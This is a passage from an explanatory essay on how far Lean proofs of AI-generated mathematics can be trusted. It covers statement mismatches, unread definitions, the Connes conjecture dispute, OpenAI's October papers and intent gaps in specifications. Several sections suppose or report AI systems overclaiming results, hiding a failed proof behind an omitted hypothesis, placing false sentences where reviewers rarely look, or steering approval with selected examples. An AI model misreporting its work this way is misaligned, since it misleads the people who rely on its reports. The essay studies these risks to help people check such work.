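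Such errors can inflate the scores of AI systems. Ospanov and colleagues paired an AI that translated problems into Lean with another that proved them. One pair scored 77.5% on the original test problems when counting every proof that Lean accepted, but 49.2% when the translated statement also had to match the competition problem. The researchers also found that automated judges were too generous. An AI judge passed 97.5% of one translator's output, while human reviewers passed 62.7%. Those systems date from 2025, and translation has improved since.

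A 2026 audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically certified. A large gap between these numbers is expected, because deciding whether a formal statement matches an English sentence usually takes judgement. A computer can certify formal facts, such as that a statement is false or that its hypotheses contradict each other.

Some mismatches are harmless. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover, to prove Erdős problem 124 from the statement in the Google DeepMind collection, which at first had an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis can make a theorem weaker than intended, but Aristotle's proof never used this one, so it also proves the statement without it. The naive bill theorem is different because its proof depends on the assumption that n divides T.

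### Definitions that almost nobody has read

Buzzard's line about Fermat takes seconds to check because readers already know what whole numbers and powers are, and Mathlib defines them. Many theorems use concepts that Mathlib doesn't have yet. Someone must define them, and a reader must check those definitions to know what the formal statement means.

The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, is an extreme case. According to Xena, a proposed Lean version of just the statement relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Anyone who wants to know whether that version matches the Hodge conjecture has to understand those lines or trust somebody who does.

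The classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty for a theorem with a formal proof. A group is a collection of symmetries that one can combine and undo, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them as several infinite families plus 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it. The statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and its file imports over 250,000 lines of that library. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He writes that Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

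The proof is good evidence against some errors and weak evidence against others. In its usual form, the theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If one definition mistakenly described some other group in place of a sporadic one, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. A proof therefore makes it very unlikely that the list leaves anything out.

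But a proof doesn't rule out a list that includes too much. An extra entry would leave the theorem true and might never be noticed. If the definition of one family were so loose that it admitted every simple group, the theorem would be trivial and would have a short proof. A proof that had to work through much of the known theory of simple groups is therefore evidence that the statement isn't trivial. Length alone is weaker evidence, because an AI can write a long proof of something easy.

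*The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* relies on a similar argument. Its formal proof was modelled on an ordinary one, so the result is unlikely to come from contradictory assumptions that nobody noticed. But the formal proof sometimes takes a different route and proves weaker or different intermediate results.

The Hodge conjecture has no proof, so its formal statement lacks this kind of support. If an AI announced a surprisingly short proof, the first place to look for a mistake would be the 10,000 lines of definitions.

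A formal statement is easier to trust if people wrote it before anyone had a proof. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, was checked in Lean against a statement already in the Google DeepMind collection. OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow used a statement from the same collection, with only technical changes. Whoever wrote those statements could not have adjusted them to fit a proof, though they could still have made a mistake.

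### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. One of them disproves a conjecture that Alain Connes proposed in the early 1980s. From any countable group one can construct an algebra of operators, called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups can have the same algebra, but Connes conjectured that this never happens for groups with two properties, called ICC and Kazhdan's property (T). A group is ICC if it is infinite and every element x other than the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements g⁻¹xg for g in the group. Property (T) restricts how the group can act on Hilbert spaces.

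A disproof therefore needs two different groups with both properties and the same algebra. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains how OpenAI found them. Each group combines a group H with a commutative group D on which H acts. The algebra depends on how H moves the points of a space associated with D, but not on all of D's arithmetic. OpenAI kept H fixed and changed D's arithmetic without affecting the algebra. In one version, adding any element of D to itself gives zero. In the other, some elements give zero only when four copies are added together, so the two groups are different. OpenAI extended this construction to an infinite family.

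Kallel and El Louadi measured how much a person would have to read to check what the ten Lean proofs establish. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, while the separate statement files take up 55.6 kilobytes, 379 times less. The Connes statement is only 223 lines long. But the statement files introduce 218 definitions of their own. The 22 in the Connes file include ICC, property (T) and the von Neumann algebra itself, so a reader would need to know both Lean and the specialized mathematics. OpenAI describes the whole project as "agent-reviewed" in its records. Kallel and El Louadi caution that this doesn't prove that no human read the statements.

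An objection appeared within a day. Nielsen called the disproof invalid in an abstract that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon in September. Nielsen reported tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and finding two independent failures, with Lean proofs of both, and concluded that the conjecture remained open. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the objection was that OpenAI's groups are not ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it publicly, and other commentators pointed to an apparent error in the objection's group theory. People also questioned the document's origin because its text appeared to be machine-generated. Some participants asked language models which side was right.

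Much of this dispute came from confusing what Lean had checked with what people took the result to mean. OpenAI's formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way, so if the kernel is sound, the groups in the Lean proof are ICC. If Nielsen's Lean proofs showed otherwise for the same groups and definitions, the two sets of code together would prove `False`. Nielsen's proofs must therefore be about different groups or definitions, or one side must have exploited a soundness bug.

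Kallel and El Louadi, who take no position on the mathematics, say the disagreement is about whether OpenAI's lemmas apply to the groups it used. But the kernel checks this by rejecting any proof that applies a lemma to an object that doesn't meet the lemma's hypotheses. It also doesn't matter whether the groups in the Lean code are the ones in the written paper, because any groups with the required properties refute the conjecture.

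A successful objection would therefore have to find fault with the kernel or the definitions. The August proofs used Lean 4.32.0, which still had some of the bugs found that summer, but a proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger them, so it is more reasonable to question the definitions. Kallel and El Louadi point out one detail that deserves a specialist's attention. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes, and the statement tests property (T) only on Hilbert spaces at the same level as the group. A restricted test could be easier to pass. For countable groups the restriction looks harmless, because a group that fails the full test also fails it on some Hilbert space small enough to exist at the lowest level. Still, a reader has to know about the restriction, and nothing in Lean's output would lead them to ask about it.

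The conjecture's status no longer depends on OpenAI's proof. Zhou, working independently with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, had assembled a preliminary proof by 27 July. It uses a different pair of groups, keeping both H and D fixed and changing only how H acts on D. Zhou checked selected parts in Lean. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, lists a formal version of this counterexample but labels it conditional. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* now records the conjecture as disproved, and the evidence supports that.

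People have also reviewed the ten August results directly. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments covering all ten and found no confirmed substantive error in a main result. The assessments vary in depth. One reviewer asked for major revisions to the written proof of a geometry result because some steps were too compressed to check. The Connes result had only one assessment, which was favourable. Sienicki and Sienicki helped produce some of the assessments and used AI in writing their article, so this was not an outside audit. They do not discuss Nielsen's objection.

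One review reported an error in a result about quantum games, but the reviewers had read a formula that differed from the one in OpenAI's paper. They had worked from text extracted automatically from a PDF, and the extraction had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. They withdrew the objection, though it was plausible for the altered formula.

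Sienicki and Sienicki note that Zhou's pair of groups does not confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family. That claim still depends on OpenAI's own proof and on the 22 definitions in its statement file. By late August, Kallel and El Louadi had found no public record that a qualified specialist had read the file's 223 lines and explained what they mean.

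## When the AI's explanation differs from what was checked

When an AI explains a theorem in ordinary language, the explanation is a separate claim, and no kernel examines it. This holds even for words inside the Lean file. An AI could publish the weak theorem about the simpler bill-splitting program like this:

```
/-- The program splits any bill fairly. -/
theorem naiveSplit_fair (T n : ℕ) (hn : n > 0) (hd : n ∣ T) :
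    Fair T n (naiveSplit T n)
```

The first line is a comment for human readers. Lean does not check it, and would accept the file even if the comment read "Proof of the Riemann hypothesis". Lean also does not check chat messages, abstracts, press releases or the paper that accompanies a Lean proof.

### Four faults on one restaurant bill

"Splits any bill fairly" is an overclaim, because the theorem covers only totals that n divides exactly. An AI can also overclaim about a good theorem. For example, it might say that `splitBill`, the correct program, picks at random who pays the extra cent. The theorem doesn't support that claim, and the program always charges any extra cents to the people at the front of the list.

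Suppose the AI drops the word "any" and writes that Lean has verified that the program splits the bill fairly. This omits a hypothesis but makes no definite claim about all bills. A person splitting a 100-cent bill with two friends will still think the message covers their case, but the proof doesn't cover it.

Mathematicians constantly leave out hypotheses, usually because their colleagues know them. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that compares the hypotheses of a Lean theorem with the assumptions in the source paper and marks those the paper never stated. Announcements for a wider public leave out more. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, but doesn't mention the external force that the proof uses. The official prize problem allows such a force, so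 the omission doesn't affect OpenAI's claim to have solved it. But a reader could easily conclude that a singularity can develop without an external force.

Even software that only displays a formal statement can drop part of it. Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026), in *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, describe a fault in how a recent release of Isabelle printed certain pairs. The printed version didn't show that both entries had the same type, so feeding it back into Isabelle produced a more general expression than the original. They have since repaired the fault.

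An AI can also mislead with a true sentence. "The proof compiles, has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms" is accurate for `naiveSplit_fair`, but a reader will probably conclude from it that the program works. Fact-checking the sentence won't reveal the problem. The reader has to notice that it doesn't say what the theorem states.

In an argument mismatch, the AI's explanation gives different reasons for a result than the proof does. For example, a proof that `splitBill` charges the right total might let q be the whole-number part of T divided by n, and r the remainder. Then r people pay q + 1 and the other n − r pay q, which comes to nq + r = T. Suppose the AI instead says that each person pays the exact share rounded to the nearest cent, and that the rounding errors cancel. The theorem is still true and the program still works, but the explanation is wrong, because rounding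 would collect 99 cents on a 100-cent bill for three people and 201 cents on a 200-cent bill. This doesn't affect someone who only runs the program, but someone who follows the explanation to rewrite it for another phone will get many bills wrong.

### Mistakes and deception look the same

An AI that leaves out the condition "if n divides T" may have shortened its message clumsily, or it may have tried to prove the full theorem, failed, and hidden the failure. The text would be the same either way, so the reader can't tell which happened.

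A record of the AI's attempts would help, but readers seldom get one. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs OpenAI released in October came with the prompts and a condensed account of what the model had tried. For the rest, nobody outside the company can see what the model tried before it settled on the theorem it reported.

People also make unreliable statements about checked proofs, sometimes as a joke. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, he said he had not published a written version because it would be more than 250,000 pages long. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that the number was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. By then two Lean organizations had confirmed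 the proof, but their check did not cover his statement about its length.

Whether the AI made an error by accident or on purpose hardly matters for a single message, since anyone who compares the message with the formal statement will catch the error either way. It matters when a person checks a sample and trusts the rest. Accidental errors can appear more or less anywhere, so a clean sample is good evidence about the rest. A system that misled people on purpose would put its false sentences where it expected nobody to look, so a clean sample would be much weaker evidence.

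### What came with OpenAI's 722 papers

The papers OpenAI released on 6 October concern 372 open problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% of these fully and settled special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the problems. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

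In a November post on Xena, Buzzard looked at the Lean code, which came with about 45% of the 722 papers. The three withdrawn papers, which had a sign error, had no Lean code. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, he found around 38, or 13%, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. The 290 can't be a simple count of papers with code, since 45% of 722 is about 325. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) named the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture about the foundations of topology, as probably another example.

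Buzzard's own example is paper 194, on Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture concerns multiplicity, a whole number that measures how far a ring is from being well behaved at a point. Lech proposed that the multiplicity can't go down when one passes from a ring to a larger one of a certain kind. OpenAI's paper contains a claimed proof with no restriction on the ring's dimension, characteristic or residue field. The main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not Lech's conjecture, although Buzzard calls it an impressive achievement.

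Buzzard points out that OpenAI never said Lean had checked the conjectures. The company said only that the code went with the papers, and his impression is that it published before some of the formalizations were finished. But anyone who sees a famous conjecture, a paper that claims to prove it and a Lean file side by side will naturally suppose that Lean has checked the conjecture. So most of the 38 cases are true statements that can lead readers to a false conclusion. Buzzard adds that many of the other files have not been systematically tested either, though he has no reason to expect them to fail.

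OpenAI could have prevented this misunderstanding with a notice of a few lines in each paper. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), whose text and proofs AI agents wrote under a human author's direction, includes such a notice. It lists what the Lean code covers, which results from other papers the code takes as hypotheses, and where the formal statements differ in form from the text. The author also reports personally checking the main Lean definitions and statements. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) argues for measuring every formalization project similarly, against each definition, lemma and theorem in the paper. By that measure, paper 194 would get credit for its corollary but not for its main theorem.

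DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, are much harsher. In 1979 they had argued, with Alan Perlis, that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and using it. They call the October release industrial pollution because it floods a community with limited attention. They underrate a Lean proof whose statement is right, which removes most of the need for people to search the argument for errors. But somebody still has to read what each file states, and when hundreds of files arrive on one day, most of those statements will probably go unread.

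### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

OpenAI described the Lean code for its September proof about fluid flow as a formalization of the results in the written paper. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean code is not a faithful translation of the paper and therefore does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

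They trace the problem to how AI systems turn written proofs into Lean proofs. The AI receives a Lean statement and a written proof, then revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in this procedure tests whether the Lean proof still follows the written proof's reasoning. If the written proof contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from that reasoning.

In one of two small experiments, ChatGPT received a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the faulty version gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors instead.

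In the other experiment, the written proof was correct. It showed that the square of a real symmetric matrix has a non-negative trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) by first changing to a basis in which the matrix is diagonal. ChatGPT's version skipped the change of basis and used the symmetry directly to write the trace as a sum of squares. The Lean proof was valid in both experiments, so a reader who saw only that it had passed could not have known whether the written argument was sound.

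The Navier–Stokes paper documents two mismatches. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an equation in terms of a given function F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written version needs m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean version needs m + 5. The difference comes from how the two proofs sum an infinite series with one term for each two-dimensional frequency k. In the paper, the terms shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻³, and 3 is the smallest whole-number power that makes the sum finite. The Lean proof uses the fourth power instead, which requires one more derivative of F.

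The other mismatch is in an argument that two solutions with the same starting data are equal. One step bounds an integral involving the difference between their pressures. The written bound depends only on the size of the difference between their velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and neither bound obviously implies the other. The Lean proof splits the integral differently and uses different inequalities.

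In both cases, GPT-6 Astra found the discrepancy in just over three minutes when asked directly about that passage. The manual comparison took much longer.

These examples show that Lean did not check OpenAI's written paper line by line, which is less than the title of Bastounis and colleagues' paper suggests. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The five-derivative bound is weaker than the written one, but it was enough for the final theorem, since otherwise the Lean proof would not have passed. A specialist can derive the four-derivative bound with a short calculation by hand, so the mismatch casts little doubt on it. OpenAI's phrase about formalizing "results" does not imply a line-by-line check, but many readers would take it that way.

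The text and code can also differ because of the order in which they were produced. Sienicki and Sienicki report that, for OpenAI's ten August results, people prepared the papers with a model's help and the model formalized the results afterwards.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that they informally summarize as showing that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. It starts from an invented textbook passage whose author lists infinitely many polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one. The author then defines n as the least whole number for which an equation built from that polynomial has no solution in whole numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

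If n exists, the remark is trivial. If the equation has a solution for every whole number, n doesn't exist and r is undefined, so a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. Lean makes it easy to translate it anyway, because its function for the least member of a set of whole numbers returns zero when the set is empty. For the equation x + y = n, which always has the solution x = n and y = 0, the code gives r the value 1 and Lean accepts the proof.

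A translator that never makes this mistake has to determine whether n exists. With nine or more unknowns, equations of this kind can encode the behaviour of any computer program, and n's existence can then depend on whether a given program runs forever on at least one input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, in every case, whether another program will halt. Deciding whether n exists is harder still, because no program could do it in every case even with a device that solved Turing's problem. Bastounis and colleagues add further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of n to construct passages at every higher level of difficulty, with no upper limit.

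The theorem therefore rules out a translator that gives either a faithful translation or a correct refusal for every passage of this kind. It does not show that any particular paper is impossible to translate, just as Turing's result has not stopped people from proving that particular programs halt. The theorem also allows for a translator that sometimes reports that it can't tell, or asks the author.

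In ordinary mathematics, authors normally show that an object exists before they use it, and a translator can translate that argument too. The bill-splitting program divides by n, which makes sense only if n isn't zero, and the hypothesis `n > 0` immediately rules that out. So the theorem has almost no bearing on whether an AI described the bill program correctly, or on why the Lean file for Lech's conjecture contains a corollary. Bastounis and colleagues are right to warn that a translation can compile without being faithful, but this practical warning doesn't depend on the theorem.

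### When a reader needs the argument

Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, quotes de Moura as calling mistakes in stating problems "serious", and reports that differences in how a proof is argued concern him less if the result still stands. He is right if a person only wants to know whether a theorem is true, because a muddled explanation of the proof can't make the theorem false if Lean has checked the correct statement.

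But some readers rely on more than the theorem. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another paper can't cite the Lean proof for it, because Lean checked a different bound. A programmer who adapts a verified program to a new purpose needs to know why it works. De Moura's reply doesn't support the main theorems of the 38 papers Buzzard singled out, for which the written argument is still the only evidence. Mathematicians also often value a proof for its ideas, which is why many were unhappy to receive a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as millions of lines of Lean with no paper.

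Cole reports that the group of Martin Vechev, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, audited AI-assisted mathematics from OpenAI and Axiom along with 29 other proofs, and found many papers that did not match their code. In several cases the paper's method differed from the reasoning in Lean. The group has built a tool, HumanLean, that formalizes a paper in a form people can read, including its assumptions and the outside results it cites. In a test on nine papers, human reviewers found no mismatches.

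Nine papers are too few to show that mismatches are rare. Buzzard found Lean code without the main theorem at a rate of 13%. If HumanLean's formalizations had serious mismatches at the same rate, a test of nine would still have a more than 25% chance of finding none. The problems Buzzard and Vechev found overlap only in part, since Buzzard's 38 cases were missing main theorems and some of Vechev's were differences in method, but Cole's article presents them as the same problem. De Moura doubts that another AI tool is the solution.

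### How often AI summaries overstate a result

The best-known measurement comes from the empirical sciences. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the texts supported, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by humans. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

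The fault is close to the one in the bill example. Changing "the drug helped these patients" to "the drug helps patients" drops a condition, just as "splits bills fairly" drops the condition that n divides T. But the figures may not apply to Lean. Those models are now well out of date, and a formal theorem lists its hypotheses explicitly, which should make them harder to overlook than a qualification deep in the text of a medical paper.

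Recent work on Lean mostly compares papers with code and leaves out what an AI tells its user. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalized 20 research papers in optimization. All of its code compiled without gaps, but the team still corrected it by hand before release.

In one small case that does concern explanations, Artificial Wasteland checked its own Lean files, and six kernels accepted all of them. But when AI agents compared the site's text with the files, they found 13 sentences that claimed more than the files prove. The site corrected those and left another 20 discrepancies for later. Most of the 20 were model gaps, where a file proves something about its own definition but the page describes the real thing the definition stands for. The site did not report how many sentences the agents read, so the rate of overclaiming is unknown.

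Meta's project to formalize 26 textbooks, for which it announced 45,000 verified declarations, drew sharper criticism. Bastounis and colleagues quote replies from the Lean community's chat server. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of one book's target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and concluded that the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained. These comments concern particular books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but left most of that checking to other AI systems.

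## When the theorem is what was asked for but not what was wanted

Suppose the AI avoids all of these mistakes. It writes the correct program, `splitBill`, proves `splitBill_fair`, and accurately explains the three clauses of `Fair`. The person agrees that this is a fair way to split a bill and uses the program at dinner with two friends. One friend has already eaten and orders nothing. The bill comes to 100 cents, and the program charges her 33 cents, or 34 if she is first on the list.

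The person got the equal split they asked for, but they did not want their friend to pay for other people's food, which makes this an intent gap.

A mismatch between the English statement and the Lean statement is easier to find, because one can compare the two texts. In the restaurant example, the English and the Lean agree, but neither expresses what was wanted, which nobody wrote down.

The logician J. Barkley Rosser raised the general problem in a passage that De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) used as an epigraph. He asked how someone who claims that a precise definition equals a vague intuition intends to show it. A proof assistant can't compare the two, because it has access only to the definition.

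### Zave and Jackson's scheme

In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how a program's specification relates to what its users want. They separate the machine, meaning the computer with its program, from the environment, the part of the world it is supposed to affect. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses three letters:

- R, the requirement, is what the customer wants to be true in the environment.
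- E, the domain assumptions, are facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does.
- S, the specification, is what the machine must do at its boundary with the environment.

The requirement has to follow from the other two by logic alone, which Jackson writes as E, S ⊢ R. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023).

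Jackson's example is a lift. The passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the program can only switch the motor and read the sensors. The specification might require the program to run the motor upwards until the sensor at the right floor comes on, then switch it off. Where the car stops then depends on two facts about the equipment. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let it rise 12 inches instead, it halts 3.75 inches above the floor, even though the program has done exactly what the specification requires.

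A proof of the lift program would show that it switches off the motor when the sensor comes on, but the theorem need not mention the car. Engineers can also write E and R in Lean and have it check that R follows from E and S, which is a good way to find a missing assumption. Lean would take E as a hypothesis, so someone would still have to measure how far the car travels. Someone would also have to ask the passengers what they want.

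For the restaurant bill, S is `Fair`, and R is that everyone at the table pays a fair amount. The domain assumptions include that the typed total matches the receipt, that n is the number of people at the table, and that the phone runs the program as the Lean code describes. If somebody types 1000 instead of 100, the program splits 1000 cents correctly and everyone overpays.

The mistyped total is a model gap, which in Zave and Jackson's scheme means a domain assumption is false. An intent gap can remain even when every domain assumption is true, because the specification and those assumptions together may not give the person what they wanted.

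People can miss an assumption because they use the same words differently. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells Nancy Leveson's example of a computer-controlled chemical reactor. After a fault, the computer was required to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged. The engineers meant quantities such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought of software values, such as the setting of the valve that adds catalyst. When a fault occurred just after the valve had opened, the program left it open and the reactor overheated. Leaving the valve unchanged would have met the engineers' requirement only if it also kept the temperature steady, and at that moment it did not.

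An AI can also add assumptions just to make a proof work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which discusses AI in chip design, proposes an "assumption ledger" that separates real guarantees about the environment from restrictions added to make the proof easier. A ledger for the bill would list `n > 0` as a real guarantee and the simpler program's `n ∣ T` as a restriction.

A true assumption can become false once people start using the program. Friends who usually order similar meals might stop doing so once they know the app will split the bill equally. Jackson therefore requires E to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running.

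### Cantwell Smith on models and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen, and the station was picking up its own radar signals reflected from it. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues that proving the system correct would not have prevented the false alarm. The designers' simplified model of the world left out the moon's reflection. They would have written the specification using the same model, so the program could have satisfied it and still reported an attack.

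Smith argues that a proof of correctness compares two descriptions, the program and the specification, which both depend on the same model. The proof doesn't compare that model with the world, so he would replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". Simulations have the same limitation because they also test a program against a model.

Every model has to leave something out. Some traffic lights detect waiting vehicles by their metal, and bicycles often contain too little to trigger them. Smith also imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use at most 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, as could a machine that hurls projectiles whenever someone opens the door. A good refrigerator might fail them if a customer put a running toaster inside. Human readers use common sense to fill in what a contract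 leaves out. An AI can now fill in much of what is missing when it drafts a specification, but a kernel checks only what is in the formal statement.

Smith shows that a proof cannot establish that its model is adequate. He doesn't show that every model is inadequate, and he accepts that some areas, such as warehouse inventories, are regular enough to model fairly well. Another of his objections, that people could verify programs of only a few hundred lines in 1985, is weaker now that AI has made much larger proofs practical. But a longer proof still wouldn't have revealed that the model left out the moon.

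Jackson's partial remedy is to build descriptions from terms that people can reliably apply. "Flight" is a poor basic term for an airline's software, because people may disagree about whether a cancelled flight is a flight. The total on a restaurant receipt is easy to identify, but "what each person ordered" is harder, because two people may share a dessert that only one of them asked for.

### Is there a definite intention to match?

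Calling a specification correct seems to assume that the person already has a definite intention that it should match. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues) reports on a September 2025 seminar whose participants found they did not even agree on what a specification is. One working group described validation as checking a formal model against the real world or against the mental models of the people concerned. The first check can reveal a model gap and the second an intent gap, but a person's mental model must be clear enough to compare for the second check to work.

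In the first case, a person never thought about a friend who orders nothing. If asked beforehand, they would probably have answered immediately that she should pay nothing, so it makes sense to say that they wanted this all along and that the specification was wrong. Smith gives a similar example of a program meant to find two factors of a number C. Its specification requires only that A × B = C, so for 14 the program returns 1 and 14 when its author expected 2 and 7. If the author rules out 1 as a factor, −1 and −14 still satisfy the specification.

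On this view, a correct specification agrees with every answer the person would give if asked. One disagreement is enough to show that a specification is wrong, but nobody can ask about every case to confirm that it is correct. The person also has no answer yet to some questions. Suppose the friend who ordered nothing eats half of someone's chips. The person may have no view on what she owes until they think about it, so a specification that covers her case includes a decision they had not already made.

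At the seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed questioned the common assumption that a written requirement already contains everything needed to formalize it. He compared how people and AI agents turned requirements for search-and-rescue drones into formal designs. The people repeatedly reformulated the problem before settling on a meaning. The AI agents tended to commit to details too early and produced documents that only looked like specifications, which he called "specifictions". AI agents have improved since 2025, but if nobody has decided what a requirement should mean, a better agent still can't discover the answer.

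A person can also want two things that conflict. Suppose they want equal shares, to avoid arguments, but also want anyone who orders nothing to pay nothing. If one person pays zero, the third clause of `Fair` limits everyone else to one cent each. With n people, the shares then total at most n − 1 cents, so for three people no program can meet both wishes on a bill above two cents. An AI could use formal methods to prove this and show the person the conflict, but the person would still have to choose which wish to give up or limit, because logic does not determine that.

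Different people may also want different things. The diner who ordered the most expensive dish may prefer equal shares, while the one who ordered nothing does not. Smith describes a chain in which the public wants peace, the President takes this to require a strong defence, and eventually a technician writes a program to tell two volts from four. He asks whose intent the program must match to be correct. Shaw makes a similar point about social problems with many competing objectives and no clear test of success. A specification for such a problem can be correct only relative to what a particular person wants or to a compromise people have agreed on.

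Finally, a person may see the result and realize they don't want it. Suppose they decide that people should pay for what they ordered, plus a 15% tip. For orders of 60, 40 and 0 cents, the total is 115 cents and the shares are 69, 46 and 0. This seems right until they notice that the friend whose birthday they are celebrating owes the 69 cents. They may never have wanted someone to pay on their own birthday, so that the specification was wrong from the start, or they may have changed their mind, so that it was right when they approved it but is now out of date. They may not know which is true.

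The proof remains valid either way, but people may later withdraw their approval of the specification. Shaw suggests recording where each claim about a system came from and how much confidence it deserves, so that people can revise it later. Showing people examples before they approve a specification also helps, but whoever chooses the examples has some influence over the decision. An AI that showed only dinners where everyone ate the same meal could win approval for equal shares of the bill without saying anything false.

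One can avoid these difficulties by judging a specification against an existing program instead of against what someone wants. *AfterVibe* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent tries to reproduce a program's behaviour from the specification alone. This can show whether the specification describes the program accurately. But a specification for equal shares could easily pass, because the original program also charges the friend who ordered nothing.

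### Lahiri's case for formalizing intent

Shuvendu Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that turning what users want into checkable specifications is now the main bottleneck for reliable software. He uses "intent gap" more broadly, for any difference between what a user means and what a program does, so his term also covers statement mismatches and ordinary bugs.

Lahiri argues that AI writes code faster than people can review it, and that its mistakes are hard to spot because the code usually looks right and passes a few tests. Tools that can check code against a specification already exist, but they are useless without one. Even a simple request can be ambiguous. Removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both, and an AI will often just pick one of these readings.

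Lahiri does not want a complete formal specification for every program. He describes a range, from single examples to languages in which the specification is detailed enough to generate the program:

| Form of specification | Example for the restaurant bill | How to check or use it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | For 100 cents and three people, return 34, 33 and 33 | Run the program on this input |
| Code contract | Report an error if the shares do not sum to the total | Check the condition whenever the program runs |
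| Logical contract | The three clauses of `Fair` | Prove them for every allowed input |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description of the split in a small language for dividing money | Generate the program with a verified tool |

The last form already works in some specialized areas. The 3DGen system used AI to translate written descriptions of 20 network data formats into a small formal language. A verified tool then generated programs to read those formats.

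Specifications can be wrong too. Lahiri's central point is that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification captures what they meant, though automatic tests can help. Lahiri calls a specification sound on a set of tests if it accepts every correct output, and measures its completeness by how many altered, incorrect outputs it rejects. For 100 cents and three people, `Fair` accepts 34, 33 and 33. It rejects 33, 33 and 33 because they sum to 99, and it rejects 100, 0 and 0 because they are too unequal.

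These measures can find errors that experts miss. Expert reviewers had rated one specification for finding the elements shared by two lists as "strong", but an automatic test showed that an empty list always satisfied it. But no such test of `Fair` could reveal the problem with the friend who ordered nothing, because the program's only inputs are the total and the number of people, so a test cannot represent who ordered what. Somebody has to realize that the orders matter and add them to the inputs.

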